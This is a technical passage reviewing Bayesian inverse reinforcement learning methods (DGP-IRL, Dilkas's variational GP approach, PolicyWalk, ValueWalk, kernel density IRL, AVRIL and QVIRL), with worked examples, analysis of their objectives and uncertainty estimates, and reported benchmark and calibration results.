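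b⋆ = k(x⋆, W) K_WW⁻¹ ṽ, then r⋆ = k(b⋆, Z) K_ZZ⁻¹ ũ

For example, suppose both kernels are exp(−½d²) for inputs a distance d apart. The feature layer has inducing points at 0 and 2 with latent features 0 and 2, and the reward layer has inducing points at 0 and 2 with rewards 1 and −1. A new state at x = 1 gets a latent feature of 1.07 and a reward of −0.10.

States far from the demonstrations are more troublesome. At x = 10, neither inducing point is informative, so the latent feature returns to its prior mean of 0. Latent position 0 has a reward of 1, so DGP-IRL assigns the new state a reward of exactly 1, the same as for x = 0, a state the demonstrator visited repeatedly. A single GP would have predicted 0, its prior mean. If we kept the variance of both layers, excluding the added noise, and left u and v fixed, the predicted reward would have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of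 0.77.

### The missing infinite constant

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes finding the peak of a posterior as, intuitively, variational inference restricted to point masses. Formally, variational inference breaks down under this restriction because the entropy of a point mass is minus infinity. A Gaussian with standard deviation s has entropy log s + 1.42, which falls without limit as s approaches zero. If the bound included the entropies of u and B′, it would be minus infinity, which is a valid but useless lower bound on the log evidence.

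On a computer, the constant is finite. *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) suggests treating a point mass as a uniform distribution over an interval the size of the machine's precision, ε, which has entropy log ε. In double precision, this is about −36 per value. A 32-by-32 grid with two latent features and 100 inducing rewards has 2,148 values with point masses, so their entropies would total about −77,000.

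Leaving out this constant makes the objective usable, but the objective is then no longer a bound on the evidence. The earlier two-road example, which has one unknown, shows the problem. With a prior variance of 0.0001, the evidence was 0.125, while the largest value of likelihood times prior density was 5.0. Their logs are −2.08 and 1.61, so the supposed lower bound is above the log evidence. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) makes the same criticism of point masses in models that represent data as combinations of a few learned patterns.

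The dropped constant does not affect comparisons between two values of ũ with the kernels fixed, because it is the same for both. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) give this argument a firmer basis in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. They examine the claim that dropout, which randomly removes parts of a neural network during training, performs approximate Bayesian inference. Its approximate posterior also contains point masses. One proposed repair replaces each point mass with a very narrow Gaussian, and another places the prior and the approximation on a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, both repairs lead to the same finite objective once a growing constant is subtracted.

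They also warn against using this objective to choose the prior's settings. Since it doesn't bound the evidence, the chosen settings may suit the approximation rather than explain the data. They suggest this may be why researchers who use dropout usually choose prior settings by testing them on held-out data.

### Changing the scale of the latent features

DGP-IRL's objective has a version of this problem, which follows from the formula for L. Suppose we halve every latent feature and the positions Z, adjust the reward layer's kernel to the new distances, and divide the feature layer's kernel variance, G and 1/λ by four. The predicted rewards, the likelihood, the prior on u, the divergence for v and the trace term all stay the same. But λ is four times as large, so (n/2) log(λ/2π) rises by n log 2.

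The true evidence wouldn't change, because the units of an unobserved feature don't affect the probability of the demonstrations. The objective rises because it includes the density of B′ at a point, and a density increases when its variable is scaled down. Including the entropy of q(B′) would have cancelled the increase exactly.

The increase can be large compared with the demonstrations' contribution. On a 144-state grid with two latent features, each halving adds about 200 to the objective. With eight demonstrations of 144 steps and five possible actions at each step, choosing actions at random gives a log-likelihood of −1,854, and no model can do better than 0. Ten halvings would therefore raise the objective by more than the largest possible improvement in fit over random choice.

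This drift does not by itself damage predictions, because halving the scale leaves every reward unchanged. Fixing the kernel variance in the feature layer would stop this kind of drift, but L would still be unreliable for comparing models. For example, a nearly constant latent feature has almost no effect on any reward, yet with λ = 100 on the 144-state grid it could add about 199 to the objective. We should therefore choose the number of latent features by how well the model predicts held-out demonstrations rather than by maximising L.

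The models in *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* have a similar problem. Point estimates tend to make entries in the learned patterns grow without limit, which researchers have to correct by hand, and the models cannot learn their noise level and sparsity independently.

As in GPIRL, the kernel variance in the reward layer can shrink to zero. Levine and colleagues used a kernel prior to prevent this, but L has no such term, so an implementation needs another safeguard, such as a fixed amount of noise in the kernel.

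### Which uncertainty is left

The only distribution with any width that training can adjust is the Gaussian for v. Differentiating L with respect to its covariance G and setting the result to zero gives

½ G⁻¹ − ½ K_WW⁻¹ − (λ/2) AᵀA = 0

so the best choice is

G = ( K_WW⁻¹ + λAᵀA )⁻¹

The demonstrations, ũ and ṽ don't appear in this formula. The demonstrations affect G only by changing the kernels, noise level and inducing points during training. If those are fixed, adding demonstrations doesn't change G.

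This happens because the likelihood uses the single value B̃, and the Gaussian for v treats that value as data. G is the covariance that GP regression would give if we had measured the latent feature at every state with noise variance 1/λ, but B̃ is itself an estimate. Suppose n states have the same features as the only inducing point, with kernel variance 1 and λ = 10. Then G = 1/(1 + 10n). The standard deviation is 0.30 for one state and 0.03 for 100, even if the demonstrator visited none of them.

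The exact posterior for v, by contrast, would be wide if the demonstrations hardly constrained the reward, because many values of the latent feature would remain plausible. More demonstrations would usually narrow it. Error bars based on G would therefore make the latent features look well established merely because the map contains many similar states.

G also has no effect on the fitted reward when the settings are fixed. The only parts of L that involve ũ or ṽ are

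log p(𝒟 | r̃) − ½ ũᵀK_ZZ⁻¹ũ − ½ ṽᵀK_WW⁻¹ṽ

This is, up to a constant, the log posterior for a model in which the given features exactly determine the latent features, which exactly determine the rewards. DGP-IRL maximises it, so its reward is a point estimate, like the one from Wulfmeier and colleagues' network with a penalty on large weights. The two methods differ in which functions they can easily represent and in how they penalise complicated ones.

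Instead of point masses, Bajgar and colleagues use a multivariate Gaussian posterior over the rewards at any set of state-action pairs. They compare it with a GP prior at the same pairs, and the divergence between the two is finite.

### The case for point masses

Jin and colleagues argue that using a point mass is equivalent to using the mean of a Gaussian for prediction, which is reasonable when the aim is to plan with the inferred reward. For any policy, the expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by expected visits, so averaging the return over uncertain rewards gives the same result as computing it from the average rewards. An agent that maximises expected return and will learn nothing more about the reward therefore needs only the posterior mean.

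However, DGP-IRL doesn't compute the posterior mean. It passes a single latent value through a curved function, which generally gives a different answer from averaging the function's output over possible latent values. In the example above, the state at x = 10 had a reward of 1 under the point estimate and an average reward of 0.52 when both layers kept their variance. If the agent could instead visit a state with a known reward of 0.7, it would choose that state using the average, but the unfamiliar one using the point estimate.

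A single reward function is also not enough for the cautious policies and requests for new demonstrations that Levine and colleagues suggested, because both need a posterior that narrows as evidence accumulates.

Another advantage that Jin and colleagues give for their method is that it "guards against overfitting" through an approximately Bayesian treatment of the feature space. The formula for L partly supports this. Substituting the best G back into L combines its contributions into a single penalty for each latent feature:

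−½ log | I + λ K_XW K_WW⁻¹ K_WX |

The penalty depends on the feature layer's kernel and noise level, and is more negative for kernels that allow nearby states to have unrelated latent features. For two states that are both inducing points, with kernel variance 1 and λ = 10, the penalty is −2.40 if the kernel makes their latent features independent and −1.57 if the correlation is 0.99. Other things being equal, the penalty therefore favors the smoother kernel during training.

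The demonstrations can override this preference. If fitting them requires latent features of 1 and −1 at these two states, the smoothness term for ṽ is −1 with the independent kernel and −100 with the highly correlated one, so the objective strongly favours treating the states as different. This balance between fit and flexibility is a benefit of including v as a distribution, because maximising over v as well would lose the determinant penalty. However, the balance applies to the choice of kernel in the feature layer, not to the reward layer, and it does not involve averaging predictions over several plausible sets of latent features.

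### Results on the three benchmarks

Jin and colleagues tested DGP-IRL on objectworld, binary world and simulated highway driving. They compared it with GPIRL and linear-reward methods, measuring the expected value difference in both the training environment and new ones as the number of demonstrations varied. They report that DGP-IRL outperformed the existing methods, but they present the results as plots, so the size of the differences is hard to state precisely.

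Objectworld was the easiest test for a single GP, since the given features already separate the rewards well. It was still useful because a more flexible model could have overfitted where a simpler one was enough. The linear methods again did badly.

Binary world provides the strongest evidence for the feature layer. GPIRL's reward map differed noticeably from the true one, while DGP-IRL's was much closer. States with different rewards were mixed together in the original feature space but formed separate clusters when Jin and colleagues plotted them by their learned latent features. DGP-IRL received only the demonstrator's actions and the colours of the nine cells, with no indication that the number of blue cells mattered.

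The example in the public code repository *dgp irl* gives an idea of the amount of data. It uses a 12-by-12 binary world and eight demonstrations of 144 steps each, or 1,152 recorded choices, an average of eight per state. Ignoring the edges, a random grid of this size contains about 126 of the 512 possible colour patterns. About three quarters of the states in a new grid would have a pattern that did not appear in the first, so memorising a reward for each pattern would be little use there.

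Learning the count makes this much easier, because the count has only ten possible values and about 35 of the 144 states would have exactly four blue cells. The count is also a linear function of the nine colours, so a smooth feature layer could represent it well with roughly ten suitable inducing points. This explains how a model fitted to a point estimate could still generalise to new grids. The result shows that learned features help, but it doesn't test whether averaging over uncertain features helps, because DGP-IRL doesn't average over them when it predicts.

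On the highway task, where the best speed depends on nearby police vehicles, both GP methods did better than the linear ones, and DGP-IRL came closest to the optimal policy. GPIRL is a strong comparison here, since Levine and colleagues list it among the three best methods on this task in the supplementary material for their own study, along with FIRL and a sparse linear version of maximum entropy IRL. They also released their MATLAB code, which *dgp irl* requires, so other researchers can run both methods in the same framework.

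### What the experiments leave open

The most important missing comparison is with a neural network. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced binary world in July 2015, five months before the first version of the DGP-IRL paper, though Jin and colleagues call it a new benchmark in their abstract. Wulfmeier's network had lower expected value differences than GPIRL, both on the training grid and on new ones. It also beat NPB-FIRL, a Bayesian method that builds features from logical combinations of the given ones and would need a separate combination for each of the 512 patterns. Beating GPIRL on binary world therefore did not show that DGP-IRL was the best available method.

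We can't settle the question by comparing the two sets of plots, because the results depend on grid size, demonstration length and how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. A direct comparison would test both methods on the same grids and demonstrations. It would be most informative with very few demonstrations, because the network needed more data than GPIRL on objectworld, and Jin and colleagues present learning from few demonstrations as a main advantage of their method.

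The published results do not show whether DGP-IRL's benefit comes from its deep structure or from the variational treatment. Another useful experiment would compare two versions of the model, one that keeps the Gaussian for v during training and one that uses a point estimate of v and chooses its kernels on held-out demonstrations. If both predicted new grids equally well, the benefit would come from the two layers.

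Jin and colleagues also don't test calibration, meaning whether the true reward falls within a stated range as often as it should. As published, DGP-IRL predicts one reward per state, so it has no range to test. Adding GP variances at prediction time would provide a range, but that range would omit the uncertainty about u, and the width of v's distribution would still not depend directly on the demonstrations.

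### Later work

No independent replication of DGP-IRL seems to have been published. The README for *dgp irl* gives instructions for running the binary world example but no results for comparison. Reproducing the original plots would therefore require rerunning all the experiments, including the baselines.

Later researchers have kept using the same benchmarks to test other methods. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) trains a neural network to encode demonstrations and infer rewards from them. It used a 10-by-10 objectworld to compare this method with Bayesian IRL, linear maximum entropy IRL and Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep version, but not with DGP-IRL. The deep maximum entropy network overestimated the reward in several places and tended to give negative rewards to states that the demonstrations rarely visited. *CWAE-IRL* reproduced the scale of the rewards better, which its author attributes to a Gaussian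 prior. These observations come from reward maps, so they are weaker evidence than repeated measurements of performance.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended objectworld and binary world to demonstrators with different intentions. Each extended version has a 32-by-32 grid with six possible reward functions, one for each intention. In binary world, one demonstrator might seek the neighbourhoods that another avoids. A single reward function fitted to all their demonstrations would mix these preferences, regardless of which features it had learned.

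## Keeping a distribution over rewards: sampling and variational methods

DGP-IRL returns a single reward function because Jin and colleagues put all the probability for the inducing rewards on one value. Other researchers have kept a distribution over rewards, which can show where the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. This usually takes much more computation because each candidate reward requires solving a separate planning problem. Several methods reduce the computation by starting from action values and calculating the rewards from them.

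### A Gaussian over the inducing rewards

In student work, Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept GPIRL's prior and maximum entropy likelihood but removed its two shortcuts. In GPIRL, Levine and colleagues fit one vector u of inducing rewards and set all other rewards to their conditional mean. Dilkas gives u a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and keeps the exact conditional distribution for r:

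q(r, u) = p(r | u) N(u; μ, Σ)

The factor p(r | u) also appears in the model, so it cancels and leaves the lower bound

L = E[log p(𝒟 | r)] − KL( N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, Kᵤᵤ) )

The log-likelihood is a sum of Q − V, and Q contains the reward itself, which is easy to average. If c counts the demonstrated visits to each state, then

E[log p(𝒟 | r)] = cᵀ Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ μ − E[v]

where v adds up V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) over the recorded choices. Only E[v] has no formula, because it contains soft values.

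To maximise L, an algorithm needs the gradient of this average. Dilkas proves that, whenever the derivative exists, one can move it inside the integral for any element of μ, Σ or the kernel settings. The proof uses a bound on the soft value:

|V(s)| ≤ ( max |r| + log |A| ) / (1 − γ)

Soft values therefore grow at most linearly with the rewards, while the tails of a Gaussian shrink much faster, so the integrals stay finite.

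Only q depends on the settings inside the integral, so the gradient can be estimated by sampling rewards from q and averaging the product of V(s) and the derivative of log q. For example, suppose a driver chooses between a road with unknown reward r and a road with reward 0, and q is a Gaussian for r with mean 0 and variance 1. The soft value is log(eʳ + 1), and the derivative of log q with respect to the mean is r. A sample of r = 1 contributes 1.31 and a sample of r = −1 contributes −0.31. Their average is 0.5, which is the correct gradient. The algorithm must solve the soft Bellman equations for every sample, but it doesn't have to differentiate through the solution. Individual samples can be far from the average, as these two are, so each training step may need many of them.

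A Gaussian of this kind does well on the earlier two-road problem, in which the driver takes the first road three times. The best fit has a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.30, compared with exact values of 2.05 and 1.34. It gives a 6% chance that the second road is better, while the exact answer is 4.7% and the Laplace approximation gives 8.2%. The bound on the evidence is 0.270, just below the true 0.273. Since L can't exceed the log evidence, shrinking the kernel variance to zero can't inflate L the way it can inflate GPIRL's objective.

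Dilkas tested the method only on very small problems, and found that the fitted covariances could distinguish clear demonstrations from noisy ones but did not reflect the amount of data. The likelihood may partly explain this. In the two-road problem, the Laplace standard deviation is 1.26 after three identical choices and 0.95 after thirty, but it falls to 0.36 if the thirty choices are evenly divided. Identical choices show that the first road is better but not by how much, so the posterior can stay wide even when the data set is large. An even split narrows the posterior because it shows that the two rewards are close together.

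### A random walk through reward functions

Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't require choosing a family of distributions in advance. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the first such sampler for IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They weight each action by exp(α Q⋆(s, a)), which is the Boltzmann model of optimal action values with an extra factor α. A larger α means the demonstrator picks the best action more reliably.

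Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible reward vectors. At each step it does the following:

1. It proposes a neighbouring reward vector, which changes the current one slightly.
2. It calculates the value of every action under the current policy. With the policy fixed, these values are linear functions of the rewards.
3. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, it finds the new optimal policy by policy iteration, starting from the old one.
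4. It accepts or rejects the proposal according to the ratio of posterior probabilities.

Small changes in reward often leave the optimal policy unchanged, so the full search in the third step is needed only occasionally. The second step still has to evaluate the policy across the whole state space every time.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the chain converges quickly under a uniform prior. For N states and rewards no larger than about 1/N, it comes within ε of the posterior in about N² log(1/ε) steps. But when rewards are this small and α is fixed, the demonstrations can change the relative probability of two reward functions only by a bounded factor, so the theorem doesn't cover the sharply peaked posteriors that many informative demonstrations would produce.

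As printed, their posterior also treats the denominator of the choice probability as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Adding 1 to every reward raises Q⋆ for every action and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but without the denominator the larger rewards would appear to explain the behaviour better. Later methods keep the denominator.

In experiments on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate and led to better policies. Ramachandran and Amir also show that, for an optimal and fully specified policy, Ng and Russell's method finds the peak of this posterior under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. The comparison therefore suggests that averaging over the posterior can help compared with taking its peak.

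### From action values back to rewards

Calculating action values from rewards is slow because each value depends on the values of later states, which depend on still later ones. The opposite calculation takes a single step. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′)

with the maximum taken over the next action a′. Suppose that taking the interstate has a value of −5.6 and leads to a junction where the two available actions have values of −4 and −6. With γ = 0.9, the reward for taking the interstate is −5.6 − 0.9 × (−4) = −2. Nothing beyond the junction matters, because the two values there already include it. On the earlier 32-by-32 grid, planning took about 100 rounds of updates, while one round of this calculation recovers every reward.

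Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes a set of action values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and converts them to rewards to evaluate the prior. Changing variables from rewards to values also changes the density, so the prior for Q is

p(Q) = p_R( (I − γP)Q ) × det(I − γP)

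where p_R is the prior for rewards and P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the best policy for Q. The determinant corrects for how the conversion stretches or compresses the space. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples in practice.

The conversion is also easy to differentiate if a softmax replaces the maximum, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can be used. This method treats the current sample as a moving particle and steers it using the slope of the log posterior. The particle can travel far and still arrive somewhere probable, whereas a random jump of the same length would usually land somewhere improbable.

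Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Successive samples in a chain resemble each other, so they measured the time needed for each effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent sample:

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
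| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, better proposals made sampling about 13 times faster, and working with action values made it a further 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, so the speedup did not come from sampling a different distribution.

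In that grid, the demonstrator walked to a terminal state with a reward of 10, but the posterior for this reward included some mildly negative values. A demonstrator might go there to escape worse rewards elsewhere. In the samples, the terminal reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too. Capturing this pattern requires a joint distribution over rewards, which a point estimate does not provide.

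For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q, then calculates rewards at chosen states. This calculation requires an average over next states, which ValueWalk can estimate from a model or, more crudely, from the single next state in each recorded transition. This version adds no determinant, so it samples only an approximate posterior. On three simulated control tasks, it reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a variational method. With more demonstrations, its predictions of held-out actions also became more accurate and more certain, as they should. It took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

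### Estimating the likelihood from known rewards

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove planning from the sampler in a different way. They collect extra demonstrations from agents whose rewards are known. To estimate how likely an action is under a new reward, they average over these demonstrations, giving more weight to those with similar rewards, states and actions.

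Suppose agents with reward A take the interstate 90% of the time and agents with reward B take it 40% of the time. If a new reward is close enough to A that A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.2, the estimated probability of taking the interstate under the new reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. The sampler can test thousands of rewards this way without solving another planning problem. But if the extra demonstrations don't already exist, someone has to choose the training rewards and find a good policy for each one beforehand.

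The estimate can only be accurate near the training rewards, and covering the space of rewards becomes difficult when the reward has many unknowns. Mandyam and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by using a reward based on features, and apply the method to gridworlds and a simulated sepsis treatment task. Bajgar and colleagues, in later work on variational inference, judge that the method can still handle only very small problems.

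Mandyam and colleagues also object that a likelihood based on Q-values may lead to irrational updates, in which an observation's likelihood and its effect on the posterior disagree. The objection is reasonable if exp(α Q⋆) is used without its denominator. With the denominator, the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the formula is an ordinary likelihood and Bayes' rule applies. It may still describe the demonstrator poorly.

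### AVRIL: one set of action values for every reward

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), a method for settings such as intensive care, where an algorithm can't experiment on patients and must learn from recorded decisions alone. AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward of each state or state-action pair. The other gives a single value for Q(s, a), which the Boltzmann formula converts into action probabilities.

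The Bellman equation links the two networks. If the demonstrator goes from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the second network implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), and the first network should make this value probable. The objective adds up three terms over all recorded transitions:

log π(a | s) − KL( q(R) ‖ p(R) ) + w log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

The first term favours accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions, the second keeps the reward distribution near its prior, and the third, weighted by w, enforces consistency. Each gradient step updates both networks, so AVRIL never has to solve a planning problem inside another optimisation.

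Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that a single Q-function can't represent a whole distribution of rewards, since each reward function has its own action values. The objective shows what this does to the uncertainty. Suppose the prior variance is τ² and the mean for a visited state already equals the implied reward. Keeping only the terms that contain the fitted variance σ², we have

−(w/2) log σ² − ½( σ²/τ² − log σ² )

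which is greatest at σ² = (1 − w)τ². A weight of 0.5 halves the prior variance, and a weight of 1 or more makes the distribution collapse to a point. The designer's choice of w therefore does much of the work that the data should do. In addition, copying the entire data set doubles every term in the objective, including the divergence from the prior, and so leaves the best fit unchanged. The exact posterior would become narrower.

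AVRIL is nonetheless good at predicting actions. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to daily intensive care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. It was right 89.1% of the time, against 87.3% for behavioural cloning, which learns to copy actions directly, and 88.2% for the strongest earlier imitation method. When the decision also included antibiotics, the figures were 75.4%, 70.0% and 71.6%. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. A new policy trained only on the learned rewards was less accurate than AVRIL's own policy, at 87.5% for ventilation alone and 71.8% with antibiotics included.

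None of these results show whether the variances are accurate. In a small gridworld, Chan and van der Schaar found that the reward's standard deviation was highest where the demonstrator rarely went. This is the right general pattern, but it does not show that the intervals have the right width.

### Q-based variational IRL

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), a later method by Bajgar and colleagues, keeps a distribution over action values. On a small grid, it stores a mean for every value and a covariance for every pair of values. In larger problems, a neural network takes a state and action and returns a mean, a standard deviation and a position in a learned space. A kernel converts the distance between two positions into a correlation between the corresponding action values.

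We need the correlations to calculate rewards. Suppose that Q⋆(s, a) and the value of the next state each have a variance of 4, and γ = 0.9. If they are independent, the variance of the reward is 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.24. If their correlation is 0.95, it is only 7.24 − 2 × 0.9 × 3.8 = 0.40. So we may be unsure whether a whole region is good and still know fairly precisely how much reward one step within it brings.

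The next state's value is the maximum of several Gaussian variables, which is not Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues handle this with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, let ω be the standard deviation of their difference and let ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω. The mean of the larger one is exactly

μ₁ Φ(ν) + μ₂ Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, then compares that Gaussian with the third variable, and so on.

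If three actions have independent Gaussian values, each with mean 0 and variance 4, the maximum of the first two has a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 2.73. Treating that maximum as Gaussian and then taking the maximum of it and the third value gives a mean of 1.695, close to the exact 1.693. Using only the action with the highest mean would give 0, which would underestimate the next state's value and overestimate the current reward. Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that this simpler rule works well in most cases, because one action is usually clearly best.

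Once the maximum is Gaussian, the reward is also Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of Gaussians. QVIRL can then use an exact formula to compare its reward distribution with a Gaussian prior.

Averaging the softmax in the likelihood over these values needs a second approximation. QVIRL shrinks each difference between mean values according to its uncertainty:

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp( −α(μₐ − μₐ′) / √(1 + 3α²ω²/π²) )

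The sum covers all actions a′, and ω² is the variance of Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, a′). For example, suppose there are two actions, α = 1, and the difference in value has mean 2 and variance 4. The formula gives the better action a probability of 79%, compared with 78% from numerical integration and 88% if the uncertainty is ignored. Bajgar and colleagues also tried sampling instead of this formula, but training became unstable.

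QVIRL minimises the divergence from the reward prior, minus the sum of log p(a | s) over the recorded choices. This resembles the usual variational objective, except that QVIRL averages the probability of each choice over possible rewards before taking the logarithm, instead of averaging the log-likelihood.

The change matters when a demonstrator faces the same choice many times. Suppose a driver takes each of two roads 15 times, and the prior for the difference in reward has mean 0 and variance 4. The prior already predicts each road with probability one half, which fits the 30 choices as well as possible, and keeping it unchanged makes the divergence from the prior zero. QVIRL's objective is therefore best at the prior, with a standard deviation of 2, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.36. The objective doesn't distinguish a driver who is indifferent between the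 roads from one whose preference is unknown. As a result, QVIRL overstates the uncertainty about the reward, though the error should be smaller when few choices are repeated.

### Calibration on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested the posteriors on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. Each had five demonstrations of up to five steps, so the demonstrator visited at most 25 of the 64 states. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. They also gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use, and chose its weight w by comparing its posterior with the reference on ten separate grids. In the table, a return of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the optimal policy.

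| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Normalised return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals missed nearly half of the true rewards, and its policy was worse than acting at random. In a separate 3-by-3 grid, a weight of 0.1 left AVRIL's posterior almost equal to the prior, while a weight of 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to nearly zero in eight of the nine states.

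QVIRL's coverage is almost perfect, but coverage is a limited test here because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian that served as the prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also cover about 90% of the true rewards. If the prior's standard deviation is 3, that method would have an average log density of −2.52, only slightly below the scores for ValueWalk and QVIRL. Twenty-five choices evidently provide little information about most of the 64 rewards. QVIRL's return of 70.8 is better evidence that it learned something useful from the demonstrations.

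Bajgar and colleagues also gave the methods the same α that generated the demonstrations. When they varied it in another experiment, performance depended on the mismatch, and slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability was safer than overestimating it. The calibration results may therefore not hold for people whose behaviour departs from the Boltzmann model.

A posterior also makes cautious policies possible. In one small example, the learner knows the reward of every cell except one, and the demonstration doesn't show whether that cell is worth crossing. With the posterior mean, crossing it has a value of 8.0 and going around has a value of 5.2. With the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so a cautious agent goes around.

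On the 100 gridworlds, the cautious policies maximised the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. Measured against the reference posterior, they raised this average from 59.9 to 62.1 for ValueWalk but only from 49.0 to 49.7 for QVIRL. QVIRL's return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. QVIRL seems to approximate the centre of the posterior better than its tails, which matter most for avoiding rare but serious losses.

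QVIRL's uncertainty was more useful for deciding where to ask for another demonstration. On the gridworlds, with up to 30 requests, QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In a simulated lunar landing task, choosing starting states with QVIRL worked much better than choosing them at random.

### Learning from Atari screens

Bajgar and colleagues then trained QVIRL on raw images from two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations of each. They compared it with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of soft action values:

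| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL and IQ-Learn scored within experimental error of each other. QVIRL gave the held-out actions much higher probabilities than any other method did. Part of this advantage comes from averaging over uncertain values, which avoids the near-zero probabilities that a confident but wrong point estimate can produce.

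These games show that a method with a reward posterior can learn from images, which earlier Bayesian IRL methods had not done. They don't directly test calibration, because no sampler could produce a reference posterior at this scale. The continuous version of QVIRL, unlike the gridworld version, also needs a hand-chosen weight on the divergence from the prior. If that weight and the batch size stay fixed, duplicating every demonstration leaves the expected training loss unchanged, so the width of the posterior again depends partly on a setting instead of the amount of data.

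### Replacing optimal values with soft values

Of these methods, only Dilkas's uses the maximum entropy likelihood. PolicyWalk, ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL all use the Boltzmann model of optimal action values, which makes different predictions from the maximum entropy model when routes branch. Kernel density IRL estimates its likelihood from examples, so it would approximate the maximum entropy model if the training agents followed soft policies.

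Bajgar and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL can accommodate a different model of the demonstrator by changing the likelihood. For ValueWalk, the Bellman equation would have to change as well, with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. Chan and van der Schaar give the resulting formula for rewards that depend on states and actions. When the reward depends only on the state, as in GPIRL, it becomes

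r(s) = V(s) − log Σ exp( γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

with the outer sum over actions. Suppose V(s) = −5 and two actions lead to states with soft values of −4 and −6. With γ = 0.9, the reward is −5 + 3.45 = −1.55. A sampler could therefore propose soft values, calculate the rewards in one step, and evaluate GPIRL's prior and likelihood without planning.

The determinant would also be simpler to justify. ValueWalk's formula is exact for a true maximum, but only approximate for the softmax it uses to obtain gradients. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is exactly the soft policy, so in the maximum entropy version det(I − γP) would be both smooth and exact, where P is the state transition matrix under that policy. The soft policy changes with every proposal, so the sampler would have to recalculate the determinant each time. On a 32-by-32 grid, a general method for calculating it takes far longer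 than planning, but a method that exploits each cell connecting only to its neighbours needs about a million multiplications, fewer than planning needs.

QVIRL's approximation to the softmax integral would work unchanged with soft action values, because the soft policy is a softmax of them. Clark's formulas would not, because they are for a maximum and the next state's value would be a log-sum-exp. For two independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 4, the log-sum-exp has mean 1.34 and the maximum has mean 1.13. Values could still be combined two at a time, because the log-sum-exp of three values equals the log-sum-exp of the third value and the result for the first two, but each step would need a numerical integral over one variable. IQ-Learn's Atari scores suggest that soft values are practical at that scale, at least for a point estimate.

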